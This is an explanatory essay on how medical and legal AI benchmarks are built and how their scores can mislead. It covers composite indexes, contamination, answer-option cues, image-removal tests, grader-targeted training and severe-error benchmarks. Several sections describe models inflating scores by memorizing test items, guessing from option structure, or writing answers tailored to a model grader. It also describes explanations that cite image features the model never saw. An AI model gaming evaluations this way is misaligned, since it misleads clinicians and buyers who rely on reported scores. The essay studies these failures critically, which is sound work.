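A composite index combines several tests into one number using fixed weights. Artificial Analysis publishes one for healthcare and one for law. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each ability comes up in that field's tasks.

Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* has six components. Here they are with two invented models:

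| Component | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and health knowledge | 25% | 80 | 60 |
| Long office projects | 25% | 50 | 70 |
| Reasoning over long medical records | 15% | 50 | 50 |
| Workflows in business software | 15% | 40 | 60 |
| Avoiding made-up answers on health | 10% | 90 | 60 |
| Hard reasoning questions | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| Index | | 60 | 60 |

The models have the same overall score but suit different uses. Model A is the better choice for a doctor looking up drug interactions, because it answers medical questions more accurately and fabricates less. A clinic that wants to automate its appointment desk might reasonably pick Model B.

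Only half of the healthcare index's weight comes from tests about health, and HealthBench isn't included. Another 40% comes from AA-Briefcase, in which agents work through business projects, and from support and operations workflows in simulated office software. A model can therefore raise its score by getting better at office work. Including these tests makes some sense because hospitals have plenty of office work, but a gain on them isn't a good reason to trust the model's advice on symptoms such as chest pain.

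In Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index*, legal knowledge counts for 30% of the score and avoiding made-up answers about law counts for 15%. The other 55% comes from office projects (25%), reasoning (15%), long documents (10%) and business software (5%). The index leaves out the company's own version of Harvey's benchmark, in which a material hallucination removes all credit for a task, so that rule doesn't affect index scores.

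Combining tests also requires converting their scores to a common scale. For its general Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis converts an AA-Briefcase Elo rating by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. If the healthcare index uses the same conversion, a model can gain one index point through either 80 more Elo points on business projects or four more percentage points of accuracy on medical knowledge. The index would then treat an 80-point Elo lead, which means winning about 61% of comparisons, as equal to four more correct medical answers in every hundred. There is no correct conversion, and a different choice could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

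In the published rankings, Claude Opus 5.5 leads the healthcare index with 58 at its maximum effort setting and 56 at the next one down. Claude Sonnet 5.5 follows with 54. The two-point difference between Opus's settings is as large as the gap between second and third place. Gemini 4 Neon leads the legal index with 64. The two indices have different components and weights, so the higher legal score doesn't show that models are better at law than at medicine.

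### Linking tests through shared models

*Item response theory* is a more principled way to compare results from different tests. Exam boards use it to put different versions of an exam on a common scale. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the chance of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

This is the Elo formula in different units, with a question in place of the opposing player. Fuller versions add a number for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones, and a minimum chance of a correct answer, to account for guessing.

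Suppose model X scores 95% on an easy test and model Y scores 60% on a hard one. Those two numbers alone can't rank the models. But suppose an older model took both tests and scored 90% on the easy one and 40% on the hard one. If the questions within each test are about equally difficult, the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), show how far each new model is ahead of the old one:

- X is ahead by ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 0.75.
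- Y is ahead by ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.40/0.60) ≈ 0.81.

By this calculation, Y is very slightly stronger than X, although its score is 35 points lower. The same calculation predicts that X would score about 58% on the hard test, which someone could check by running X on it.

If a comparison relies on one shared model, anything unusual about that model distorts the whole result, so a serious analysis needs several. It also needs tests on which scores aren't close to 100%, because log-odds estimates become less precise there. On 1,273 questions, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.06 for a model that scores 60% and 0.28 for one that scores 99%. OpenEvidence's Darwin scored 660 out of 660, so its log-odds are infinite and it can't be placed on the scale without further assumptions.

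The simplest versions also assume a single underlying ability, θ. This is doubtful when one test is a licensing exam and the other is a conversation with a worried patient. A model might have memorized the exam, or be good at facts but bad at asking questions, and a single θ would hide either problem.

Linking is more promising for two runs of the same test. If Anthropic ran a few OpenAI models through its own HealthBench setup, and OpenAI did the same with a few Claude models, comparing those models' scores across the two setups would show how much of the gap comes from the graders and settings.

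### General models and clinical tools on three measures

A study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 compared general models with AI tools made for clinicians on three measures: 500 MedQA questions, 500 HealthBench conversations, and 100 real queries for which 12 clinicians rated the answers. Every system was tested on the same items within each measure, which avoids most of the problems with comparing one company's figures to another's.

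An earlier version, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), by Vishwanath and colleagues, used MedQA and HealthBench. The general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all did better than the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and GPT-5 scored highest.

That result is good evidence against assuming that a tool is better because it is labeled as medical. It is weaker evidence about which tool a doctor should use for lookups, because thorough explanations for laypeople score well on HealthBench, while clinical reference tools are designed to give doctors short answers with citations. The real queries are closer to that use, so adding them to the study was worthwhile.

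A hundred queries is a small sample, though. If raters preferred one system's answer on 60 of them and the other's on 40, the standard error on that 60% would be about five points, so the result would be barely two standard errors from an even split, the usual threshold for significance. The systems in the earlier version also date from 2025, before OpenEvidence released Darwin.

### A checklist for comparing two scores

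Two scores can support a ranking if the answers to the questions below are the same for both, or if someone has shown that the differences don't matter. The HealthBench Professional scores for Opus 5 and Astra use the same items and length formula, but different graders. The scores are enough to conclude that both models do well on clinicians' tasks, but the difference in graders alone is reason not to use them to rank the models.

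| Question | Opus 5, tested by Anthropic | Astra, tested by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Are the items the same? | 525 conversations | The same 525 |
| Which version of the model and results? | The July 2026 release | Results corrected on September 22, 2026 |
| What is the scoring rule? | Raw 73.4, length-adjusted 59.8 | Raw 68.2, length-adjusted 64.7 |
| Who or what graded the answers? | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's original setup |
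| Which tools did the model have? | None | Not given with the scores |
| How much effort did the model use? | Maximum | Not given with the scores |
| What happened to refusals and fallbacks? | Not given with the scores | Not given with the scores |
| Are there error bars? | Yes, 95% intervals | None with the scores |

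## Checking whether a score reflects the skill it is named for

Even when two models take the same test under the same conditions, both scores can overstate the models' skill. A model might have seen the questions during training, used the wrong options to work out the right one, answered a question about an X-ray without using the X-ray, or learned what kind of answer the grader scores highly. Any of these raises a score without making the model better at medicine or law.

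### Questions from the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or close copies of them. MedQA is especially vulnerable because its questions were already online when Jin and colleagues collected them.

If a model has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the rest right, its score is:

c + (1 − c) × a

If a model with a true accuracy of 90% has memorized 30% of the test questions, it will score 93%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would need to have memorized over 80% of the questions to get the same score. So contamination is unlikely to explain all of a high score, but it can easily account for the last few points, which often decide the ranking.

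Developers can search their training data for passages from the test. This finds exact copies but misses translations, paraphrases and forum posts that discuss an answer without quoting the question. Outsiders usually can't search the data, but they can give the model the first half of a question and see whether it continues word for word. An exact continuation is strong evidence of contamination, but the lack of one proves little, because a model can learn the answer to a question without being able to recite the question.

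Another check is to compare scores on old and new questions. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, a medical benchmark that can regenerate its questions, so testers don't have to reuse ones that models may have seen. However, the new questions may be harder, so a lower score on them doesn't prove that a model had seen the old ones.

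Small effects are also hard to detect with a small set of new questions. Suppose a model scores 93% on the 1,273 MedQA questions and 90% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a real three-point inflation in the MedQA score would be hard to distinguish from chance.

In law, testers can use court decisions issued after a model's training data ends, which it can't have memorized. The model must work without web search, or the test measures whether it can look up the decision. Even then, a model that memorized older cases may get a new one right, because new decisions often apply old rules.

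### Clues in the answer options

The options in a multiple-choice question give away some information. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on seeing a familiar right answer. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether the new option was correct in each, 68 questions remained.

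In one question, "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option, "Reassurance". A model that knows this patient needs only reassurance should reject the remaining options and choose the new one.

All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each gave between 18 and 25 fewer correct answers, though the article's text and table don't match on which model dropped by how many. All six models are from early 2025 or before.

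Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That is probably part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder. A model can answer the original question by picking the best option. To choose "None of the other answers", it has to rule out every other option, and exam questions often include wrong options that are defensible second choices. The study didn't test doctors, who might also do worse on the altered questions.

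A gentler check is to shuffle the answer options, which shouldn't make a question harder. *Medmarks* ran most of its multiple-choice tests once with the options in their original order and twice in random orders. Smaller models were generally more sensitive to the order. Among the leading models, Grok 4 stood out, with a gap of 11 percentage points between its highest and lowest scores on M-ARC, a small medical test.

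Some of that spread could have been ordinary randomness, so Medmarks also ran M-ARC repeatedly without changing the order. Grok 4's spread fell to 2 points, which means the order itself mattered. GPT-5.1's spread only fell from 5 points to 3, so most of its variation would probably have appeared even if the order had stayed fixed. Without this kind of control, researchers can easily mistake noise for an effect of the perturbation.

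Shuffling the answer options can't detect a clue that moves with them. If the right answer is always the longest one, a model that picks the longest will still pass. Adding options can help expose such clues, as it did on the LEXam law questions.

### Image questions without the image

If a question requires a scan or photograph, a model should do no better than chance without it. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea in a series of stress tests on models that accept both text and images. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, but the figures below come from the preprint.

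Most of the questions came from two medical journals, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each has a short description of a patient, one or more images and a list of options. Clinicians also helped identify 175 NEJM questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image. Here are the results for the two models with the highest scores on those 175:

| Change | Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
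|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Image removed, questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% |
| Options reordered, with image | 175 | 66.3% → 70.9% | 67.4% → 70.3% |
| All four wrong options replaced, no image | 175 | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% |
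| All four wrong options replaced, with image | 175 | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

The small drops on JAMA are mostly due to the test itself. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that many JAMA questions can be answered from the text alone, so answering them without the image is not a fault in the model. The JAMA score is therefore not good evidence that a model can read scans.

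The results on the 175 questions are more troubling. GPT-5 got 37.7% right without the image, far too many to be luck when random guessing would get 20%. GPT-4o got 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which counts as a mistake.

When Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's score without the image fell to chance, so its earlier above-chance score must have depended on the original set of options. The model may have seen those sets before, or the wrong options may have made the right one easier to guess, as they tend to when an exam writer builds them around it. If the options are "left lung tumor", "right lung tumor", "left lung abscess" and "left kidney tumor", the first differs from each of the others by one word, and a good guesser picks it without knowing anything about the patient. The test can't distinguish memory from this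 kind of guessing.

The evidence from reordering the answer options is weak. Without the image, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right after the reordering, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts. With the image, it got eight more right, which they attribute partly to chance. Chance could also explain the drop of ten. Without the image, reordering didn't change the score of OpenAI's o4-mini at all.

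In the image swap, the text and options stayed the same, but the new image made a different option correct. A model that reads images should change its answer, but GPT-5's accuracy fell by about 32 points. The test had only 40 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is too large to dismiss. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. A good control would be to swap in a different picture of the original disease, which keeps the answer the same, and see how far accuracy falls.

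Gu and colleagues also examined the models' explanations. Some correct answers came with descriptions of features that weren't in the image, or of an image the model had never received. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and then reasoned carefully to the wrong diagnosis. The audit doesn't estimate how often this happens, but the examples show that a convincing explanation isn't enough for a doctor to verify an answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini.

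These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier. In a rerun on newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, compared with 69 for the best earlier model. That closes about a third of the gap to a perfect score, but a single total doesn't show which weaknesses shrank.

Ordinary scores alone can't show whether a model has the skill a benchmark is named for. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, Wizwand's *Medical Visual Question Answering on VQA_RAD* lists Gemini 3.0 Pro at 74.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.4%. The newer model may be better at reading images, better at guessing without them, or both.

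### Whether the answer changes when the facts do

Tests that remove or disguise evidence measure how well a model does without it. Doctors and lawyers also have to respond correctly to new evidence, which may change the answer a lot, a little or not at all.

Medical schools have long used *script concordance* questions to test how people revise a judgment when they get new information. Suppose a doctor suspects a heart attack in a man with chest pain, but his first heart tracing is normal. Test-takers choose how this changes the likelihood of a heart attack: "much less likely", "somewhat less likely", "no different", "somewhat more likely" or "much more likely". A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question. In the usual scoring method, an answer earns the number of panelists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten panelists say "somewhat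 less likely", three say "no different" and one says "much less likely", those answers earn 1, 0.5 and about 0.17 points.

McCoy and colleagues put 750 such questions to ten models, as summarized in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The comparison group included 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams, but not the senior residents or attending physicians.

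The models typically reacted too strongly. Those trained to reason step by step overused the ends of the scale. According to The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, models treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. This error matters more for a chatbot than for an exam because a real patient's story is full of irrelevant details.

A reasonable minority answer earns only part of a point, so o3's score of 67.8% doesn't mean it was wrong about a third of the time. The method also treats the panel's opinion as the truth. If the panelists simply dislike extreme answers, a model that often chooses them loses points for its style. But the same scoring rule applied to the human groups, and the experienced doctors still did better.

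*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the preprint of the study, reports that o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o, the reverse of their usual order on medical tests. Yet Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, discusses research in which o1-preview outperformed physicians on some clinical reasoning tasks. "Clinical reasoning" evidently covers several skills, and a model can be better than doctors at some and worse at others. The ten models are all old now, so the 67.8% figure is weak evidence of how current models would do.

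Testers can check legal questions in the same way, by changing one fact at a time. A company that has been served with a lawsuit in US federal court generally has 21 days to answer it. If someone serves the company on a Friday, the last day is the Friday three weeks later. Here are three changes to that question:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| The company has a different name | Keep the same date |
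| Service happens on the Saturday instead | Move the date to the Monday after the third weekend, because the 21st day is a Saturday |
| The defendant is a federal agency | Allow 60 days |

The Monday also has to be a working day. A model that always answers "three weeks later" gets the original question and the first variation right, so it scores 50%. If the four versions count as one item and the model must get all of them right, it scores zero, which better reflects what it knows about deadlines.

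Questions with false premises are another useful check. For example, a tester can ask what Rule 94 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires, and the correct answer is that there is no Rule 94. The test also needs questions about real but obscure rules, because otherwise a model could pass by denying that any unfamiliar rule exists.

Tests like these can reveal only the weaknesses someone thought to look for. A model might handle every change of date correctly and still miss that the client signed a document giving up the right to sue.

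### Answers written for the grader

When a benchmark's rubrics and grader are public, developers can use them for training. The model writes many replies, the grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Medmarks built part of its suite for this purpose, using eight datasets that have separate training questions. It trained a small Qwen model on three of them and used a model grader to score the replies for one of the three.

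This can teach a model real skills, and it isn't cheating. But the model also learns what the grader gives credit for, such as a passing mention of a warning sign. Held-out questions won't reveal the problem if the same grader marks them.

A score may not reflect the skill it is named for if a model improves only on tasks graded by another model. In the Medmarks results, the medical model Baichuan M3 beat the general model it was built from on open-ended tasks, which are graded this way, with a win rate of 0.568 to 0.516. On tasks with checkable answers, it was slightly behind, at 0.598 to 0.603. Baichuan M3 may be better at explaining things, which matters a lot in medicine, or it may be better at writing answers that model graders score highly. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

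Someone else should grade the same replies, preferably professionals who don't know which model wrote them. If a new version gains ten points with the usual grader but three with a panel of doctors, most of the gain reflects the usual grader's preferences. A second AI grader is cheaper than a panel, and Medmarks uses two AI graders on nearly all its open-ended tasks. But two AI graders can favor the same kinds of replies, and comparing their scores won't reveal a preference they share.

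### What a correlation of 0.59 allows

A test can be full of shortcuts and still be useful if models that score well on it also do well in practice. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) looked for this relationship by comparing each model's rank on MedQA with its rank in clinical evaluations. The data came from 168 published studies, with 702 clinical evaluations of 85 models.

They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n models without ties, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

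1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

If three models finish in the order A, B, C on MedQA and A, C, B in a clinic, the rank correlation is 0.5. The average in Kim and Yoon's data was 0.59. The typical clinical task was used to compare only three or four models, so most of the correlations behind that average are very rough.

A second statistic, Kendall's tau, is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For MedQA it was 0.52. Ignoring ties, that means the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs.

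So a buyer who knows nothing else about two models should prefer the one with the higher MedQA score when making a shortlist. The correlation can't show that either model is good enough to use, because it depends only on how the models rank. If every model in the study had made twice as many dangerous errors, the correlation could have been the same.

It also varies with the task:

| Clinical task | Rank correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
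|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

MedQA scores are a better guide to how a model will perform on tasks that resemble the benchmark's multiple-choice medical exam questions than on other tasks. They are of little use to a hospital that wants a model to extract drug allergies from old letters.

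About 66% of the clinical evaluations were themselves multiple choice, and some used board exam questions, so part of the 0.59 correlation is between one exam and another. The format doesn't seem to matter much by itself, since the correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice evaluations and 0.55 for those that human raters scored. The material matters more, since the correlation was 0.76 for board exams and 0.54 for descriptions of patients.

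Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, had a correlation of 0.54 with clinical performance, almost as high as MedQA's, even though arithmetic word problems don't measure bedside skill. This is probably because the 85 models ranged from small, weak ones to GPT-4o, and the strong ones were better at nearly everything. When models differ that much in general ability, almost any decent test will rank them in roughly the right order.

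The buyer's problem is different, because the models on a shortlist today all score above 90% on MedQA. When scores cover a narrower range, they predict less. For an ordinary correlation r with a straight-line relationship, if the spread of scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation becomes:

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.59 and a spread one fifth as wide, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.14. The formula isn't exact for rankings, and one fifth is an assumption, but a narrower spread clearly lowers the correlation. A correlation of 0.59 across all models is therefore compatible with almost no ability to rank the best ones. Kim and Yoon's search also ended in January 2025, before most of today's reasoning models existed, and they statistically estimated about 42% of the medical benchmark scores because nobody had published them.

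### People use cues too

Students also learn to eliminate options, notice odd wording and guess when they don't know, yet medical boards still rely on multiple-choice exams. A doctor who had to answer a question with a missing X-ray would also guess, and her experience would help her beat chance. On this view, the stress tests hold models to a standard that nobody applies to people.

That is a fair objection to calling every shortcut a failure of understanding. But a licensing exam doesn't need to measure whether a new doctor can examine a patient, because supervisors have watched her do it for years. A model's exam score is often the only evidence for the claim that it is ready to practice medicine. The cues are also missing in real use, since a patient who describes a rash doesn't supply five possible diagnoses.

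Newer models fail fewer of these checks. The two reasoning models in the study by Bedi and colleagues lost the fewest questions, the larger models in Medmarks were less distracted by an extra wrong option, and Gu and colleagues found modest gains from one generation to the next even under their stricter conditions. The largest failures described here were all in models no newer than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, so GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may not share them.

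A 2026 study of 21 models, described in Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, found that chatbots were getting better at diagnosis when they had comprehensive information. They still did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses when information was lacking, as it usually is at the start of an appointment.

### Checking a published score

Buyers can't count on benchmark developers to have done these checks, so the checking falls to whoever relies on the score. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a list of 46 criteria that runs from a benchmark's design to its upkeep. The audit found widespread problems, including unaddressed contamination risks, a disconnect from clinical practice, and neglect of robustness and of whether models recognize uncertainty. It doesn't prove that any particular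 score is inflated.

A hospital or law firm with access to the model can do most of the work with a few hundred questions:

1. Find out when the questions and answers became public. If that was before the model's training data ended, look for a score on private or newer questions of similar difficulty.
2. Run the test twice without changes, then with the options shuffled, and then with no options at all. The difference between the first two runs shows how much variation is just noise.
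3. Remove the evidence that should decide the answer, such as the scan or the date of service. Count how often the model asks for it and how often it answers anyway.
4. Change one fact that should alter the answer and one that shouldn't. Give credit only when the model gets every version right.
5. If an AI model did the grading, have professionals grade a sample of the same replies without knowing which model wrote them.
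6. Repeat the third and fourth steps on cases from the hospital's or firm's own files, with names removed. These are less likely to be in the training data, and they are closer to the work the model would actually do.

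## Measuring severe errors instead of average quality

Suppose two models each answer 950 of 1,000 medical questions correctly. One model's 50 mistakes are all on minor points, such as whether to repeat a normal cholesterol test after four years or five. The other model's 50 mistakes are all wrong drug doses. A benchmark that weights every question equally gives both models 95%, even though a clinic could tolerate the first model's mistakes and the second model's could kill someone.

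Rubric scores have a similar weakness, because good content can offset a dangerous sentence. To tell the two models apart, evaluators have to decide which errors are dangerous and count them separately.

### Severity, omission, overconfidence and refusal

*Severity* is how much harm an error could do if someone acted on it. An *error of omission* leaves out something the person needed, while an *error of commission* recommends something they shouldn't do. *Overconfidence* means giving a wrong answer with about as much certainty as a right one. A *justified refusal* means declining to answer fully or at all because the answer would be dangerous or a necessary fact is missing.

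| | Medical example | Legal example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A tenfold overdose of insulin is severe, and a misspelled brand name is minor | An appeal deadline that is a week too late is severe, and a wrong page number is usually minor |
| Omission | Suggests painkillers for a sudden, worst-ever headache but never mentions emergency care | Explains an eviction notice but never says that the tenant must respond to the court |
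| Overconfidence | Calls a mole harmless, with no hint of doubt, after a one-line description | Presents a rule as settled when appeals courts disagree about it |
| Justified refusal | Won't suggest a new warfarin dose without a recent clotting test | Won't say whether a claim is too late without the date of the injury |

Evaluators also need a severity scale, so that two people sorting the same errors get similar counts. *MedFailBench* (Ozkan, 2026) offers one with five levels. Level 1 is awkward wording, level 3 is an answer that could mislead because it lacks a key fact, and level 5 is an answer that encourages something unsafe or gives false reassurance. One clinician wrote and reviewed the 44 invented cases, and the benchmark doesn't rank any models, so it is mainly useful as a ready-made scale for a hospital's own tests.

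### Severe harm in real consultations

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) presents a benchmark built around harm. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians chose 100 of 4,356 consultations, ten in each of ten specialties, and changed details to protect patients' privacy.

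The researchers then asked eight models for good and bad ideas about each case and merged the results into 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 9 means that skipping the action could cause severe harm, a 1 means that taking it could cause severe harm, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean the action is debatable. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

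In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted her next dose in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

The revised study's main analysis covers 20 general models and 4 clinical tools. The share of cases with at least one severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems. LiSA had the lowest rate, according to *Independent benchmark* (2026), an announcement by AMBOSS, which sells LiSA.

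Every system made fewer severe errors than an imaginary adviser that always recommends doing nothing, which would make one in 37% of cases. This counts in the models' favor, particularly where patients wait months for a specialist. But doing nothing is a low bar, because a primary care doctor who gets no advice from a model still has her own judgment.

Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, up from 76.6% in the first version of the study, which tested 31 models. This is partly due to the test's design. Wu and colleagues note that their strict AI grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. One of the prompts also asked for about 200 words, which leaves little room for every follow-up instruction. The rates therefore show what could go wrong if a doctor treated each answer as a complete plan, but they don't estimate how many patients would be harmed.

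The study's main score counts a severe error 24 times as much as a mild one. Suppose a case has one action whose omission could cause severe harm and six whose omission could cause mild harm. A plan that includes only those six covers 86% of the actions (6/7), but its weighted coverage is 20% (6/30). The final score combines this weighted coverage with the weighted share of the plan's recommendations that were appropriate. LiSA scored 86.15%, and OpenEvidence's 87.2% for Darwin is presumably on the same scale. These scores are still averages, so a buyer should also ask for the share of cases with a severe error.

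In the first version of the study, MedQA scores had no significant correlation with a safety score that weighted errors by severity, while scores on two general AI benchmarks had correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 with it.

The first version also compared models with ten internists, who answered 30 of the cases with internet search but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the internists on safety, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. Generalists had sent these questions to specialists, so specialists would probably have done better than the internists. In the revised study, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each. Their plans scored higher when they could consult GPT-5.4, although many of the physicians used it little.

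Several clinical tools beat the leading general models in the revised study, the reverse of what Vishwanath and colleagues had found on MedQA and HealthBench. Consultations between doctors are closer to what these tools are designed for, and the tools have improved since 2025. Phull (2026) reports in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's tool outscored GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Phull is Doximity's chief medical officer, but the benchmark is independent.

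About 30% of the cases became public in June 2026, so newer systems could have trained on them. To see how that would affect scores, Wu and colleagues built two systems that cheated with the public cases. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the other systems in the study showed that pattern.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions were unsafe.

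### When accuracy and safety move apart

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changes that make a model more accurate also make it safer. Its benchmark, RadSaFE-200, has 200 text-based multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist marked each wrong option that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement. A model makes a *high-risk error* when it chooses one of these options.

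Thirty-four models answered every question under six conditions. In two of these conditions, the models received passages from Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference. One used a single search, and the other used a multi-step search that ended in a structured report. An answer counts as *dangerously overconfident* if it is a risky error and the model gives it consistently when asked the same question repeatedly.

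| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| As many retrieved passages as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| A clinician's note plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
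| A clinician's note supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

Switching from the single search to the multi-step search raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but it also raised high-risk errors by 0.7 points and dangerous overconfidence by 2.3 points. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the multi-step search and received dangerous answers slightly more often.

The rise in high-risk errors is small, at between one and two questions per model. Over the whole table, accuracy and safety mostly improve together, and high-risk errors make up between 40% and 47% of all errors in every condition. A large gain in accuracy is therefore decent evidence of fewer dangerous errors, but a gain of two points isn't. (No hospital could match the bottom row, because the clinicians who wrote those notes knew the answers.)

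The results on confidence are more worrying. A *calibrated* model's confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A clinic could then send every low-confidence answer to a doctor. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer, which could serve the same purpose even though it isn't a true probability. With the question alone, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. With the multi-step search, the averages were closer, at 96.8% and 93.0%. Any cutoff that caught most of the high-risk errors would also flag many correct answers.

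Asking another model doesn't necessarily help. On each of the 15 most dangerous questions, 53% to 97% of the models made a high-risk error when given only the question. When three models voted, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions. All the models could run on a hospital's own computers, and some were very small, so the leading models of late 2026 would probably have lower rates.

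### A safety threshold set in advance

Most benchmarks report a score without defining a pass mark. Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues (2026), in *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation*, chose one before testing. The model plays the doctor in ten invented cases conducted in Japanese, and a neurosurgeon plays the patient. The model can ask up to 20 questions, then writes a medical record and proposes tests and treatments one at a time. The neurosurgeon also scores the model, giving half the points for taking the history and half for the actions it proposes.

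Three neurosurgeons agreed on the design and set the points so that a model that correctly did only the essential steps would score 80%. To pass, a model needed at least that score and no *critical mistakes*, meaning errors that could directly threaten the patient's life. The second condition is necessary because a model loses at most 50 of the 1,000 points for a critical mistake, so it could make one and still score 95%.

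The 18 models scored between 31.3% and 87.4%. Claude Fable 5 (87.4%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (80.3%) passed. GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 made no critical mistakes but scored just under 76%. Eleven models made a total of 17 critical mistakes, and a model's average score did not reliably predict whether it made any. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made one but scored 64.3%, slightly higher than the 63.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made none.

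Nine of the 17 mistakes involved one patient, a man who needed t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can cause fatal bleeding. Four models proposed it without checking his lab results, and one without checking his blood sugar. Another four recommended the Western dose of 0.9 mg per kilogram, which would be right on an American exam, instead of the Japanese dose of 0.6. For a 60-kilogram man, that is 54 mg instead of 36.

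Masuda and colleagues say that passing shows progress toward safe support for stroke care but doesn't establish that a model is ready for the clinic. They ran each model once per case, and one neurosurgeon, who knew which model was answering, scored every answer. Opus 4.7 passed by three points out of 1,000, so the five-point deduction for one more unnecessary test would have made it fail. Fable 5 scored well above the passing mark, but ten cases are far too few to show that critical mistakes are rare.

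### Invented cases and unsupported claims

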